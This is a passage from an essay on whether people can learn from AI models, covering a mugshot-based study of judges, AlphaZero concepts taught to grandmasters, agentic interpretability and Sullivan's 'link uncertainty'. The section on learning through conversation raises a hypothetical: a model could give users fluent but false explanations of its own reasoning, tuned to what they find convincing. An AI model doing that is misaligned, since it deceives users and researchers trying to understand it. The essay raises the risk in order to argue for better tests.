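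These are still correlations. A judge hears things in court that aren't in the data, and some of them may be associated with an untidy appearance. The researchers found no sign that the two features were just proxies for drug use, mental illness or poverty. They also ran an experiment in which people acted as judges after seeing each defendant's criminal record and a face that the researchers had altered at random. Participants were more likely to jail the less groomed and thinner-faced defendants. This is evidence that appearance can influence such decisions, but the participants weren't judges and their decisions were hypothetical.

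The patterns are unlikely to be accidents of the data. Ludwig and Mullainathan set aside 19,009 arrests and didn't analyse them until the journal had accepted the article. The main results on those arrests were similar.

The procedure has left most of what the network learned unnamed, since grooming alone explains only about 2.5% of the variation in its predictions. It also depends on people having a word for what they notice, so it can't produce an entirely new concept. Still, it got further than many similar projects. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a 2021 study by Pierson and colleagues, in which a network predicted patients' knee pain from X-rays better than clinicians could. The X-rays must show some damage that doctors don't yet recognise, but the researchers couldn't identify it.

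### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People can sometimes learn an idea that nobody has put into words. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became better than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read from its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the network for concepts that people don't have.

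AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations of the game. For every position, a layer of its network produces a list of numbers, z. The researchers took the continuation that AlphaZero preferred and a worse one, and looked for a list of weights v that gives the preferred continuation the higher score at each step:

v · z(preferred) > v · z(worse)

They also minimized the sum of the absolute weights. This penalty, which the Lasso also uses, limits each candidate concept to a few of the numbers in the layer.

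This produced many candidate concepts, including known ideas and ones that applied to a single position. Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways. First, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right move in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. Then they dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games could account for them at least as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

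Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each worked on three or four concepts. They solved a set of puzzles without help, studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers never named or described the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
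|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn in front of the king, then moved the bishop back to that square. The pawn's advance exposes the king, which allows White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later. If the pawn had not advanced, White would be losing. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

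All four grandmasters improved, but the evidence is weak. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts after the lesson, the same on three and worse on two. If each of the ten changes had been equally likely to be an improvement or a decline, at least eight would have been improvements about 5% of the time. Some of the new puzzles may also have been easier.

A bigger problem is that no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions, so Schut and colleagues can't tell whether the grandmasters learned particular concepts or just got used to looking for strange moves. They mention the second possibility, though they think players of this strength already look for such moves. They did include this comparison when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions than from ones chosen to illustrate a concept. They describe the grandmaster study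 as a proof of concept and call for a larger one.

If the result holds up, it comes close to meeting Krenn and colleagues' second condition, since the grandmasters applied what they had learned to new positions. But people, not AlphaZero, did the teaching by designing the search for concepts, picking the examples and planning the lessons.

Other models may be harder to learn from. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human ideas, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers.

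### Learning through conversation

AlphaZero can't answer questions as a language model can, so the grandmasters couldn't ask it why it had rejected their moves. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try a move and see how AlphaZero would reply.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that language models should actively help people understand them. Over a long conversation, the model would track what the user knows and has misunderstood, and choose its explanations accordingly. The goal is to give the user a more accurate idea of how the model works or what it knows.

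*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) objects that what a user learns depends on the questions they happen to ask, so two people may reach different accounts of the same model. This makes the method hard to reproduce or compare with others. The paper adds that a model's explanation of its own answer may be fluent without matching the computation that produced the answer.

The last objection is the most serious. A model that tracks what a user finds convincing is well equipped to give a false explanation that the user will accept. Asking users whether they feel they understand the model would not reveal this, since a false explanation can satisfy them as much as a true one.

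The chess study suggests a better test, in which researchers could ask people to predict what a model will do with new inputs, before and after talking to it, and compare their results with those of people who read a fixed explanation. Researchers would also have to decide when the model should give its answer, because people in Gajos and Mamykina's nutrition quiz learned more from an explanation when it came without a recommendation.

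### Sullivan's argument about opacity

Ludwig and Mullainathan learned something about judges without being able to follow their network's calculations. The philosopher Emily Sullivan offers an explanation of why this is possible in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (2022). She argues that the main limit on understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to what scientists want to understand in the world. Scientists need to know roughly which features the model relies on, but not every detail of the calculation. Once they know the features, their main task is to find out whether those features matter in the world.

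Sullivan applies this to the pneumonia models. The project assumed that a patient who was very unlikely to die when treated in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. This was false for patients with asthma, who got intensive care in hospital. Someone who understood every weight in the most accurate model, a neural network, would still have needed to know how hospitals treat asthma to see the mistake.

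Researchers discovered the problem because they noticed the asthma rule in a readable model and inferred that the neural network, trained on the same data, had probably learned something similar. This is a good reason to fit a readable model even when another model predicts better, because the readable one shows which links need checking. This example doesn't refute Sullivan, who agrees that scientists need to know the main features.

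The studies in this section need different amounts of checking. AlphaZero learned from the game itself, so there is little doubt that its ideas are about chess, but it is unclear whether the grandmasters learned them. In the study of judges, people clearly learned to recognise grooming, but we don't yet know whether grooming affects real decisions. An experiment with judges might answer that question, while a more transparent network would not.

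How strong the link has to be also depends on what happens if scientists are wrong, and Sullivan argues that this is partly a question of values. It makes sense to demand more evidence for an idea about which patients are at low risk than for one about a bishop move, because a mistake about patients could lead to deaths rather than a lost chess game.

A strong link isn't enough for understanding either. Krenn and colleagues' oracle would have a perfect link, since all its predictions are true, but scientists who only read its answers would understand no more than before.

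The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned in *Nature* in 2024 that AI could give scientists illusions of understanding. Scientists may believe they can explain something because they have a model that predicts it. They may also believe they are exploring every plausible hypothesis when they are exploring only those their AI tools can test.

Testing people on new cases is a good defence against the first illusion. It would have helped Kaur and colleagues' data scientists, who felt they understood the charts but missed most of the planted problems. The second illusion is harder to detect, because researchers can't tell from a study's results what its data left out. They can use a network trained on mug shots to form the hypothesis that grooming matters, but the photos don't record what the defendant's lawyer said, which may also have swayed the judge.
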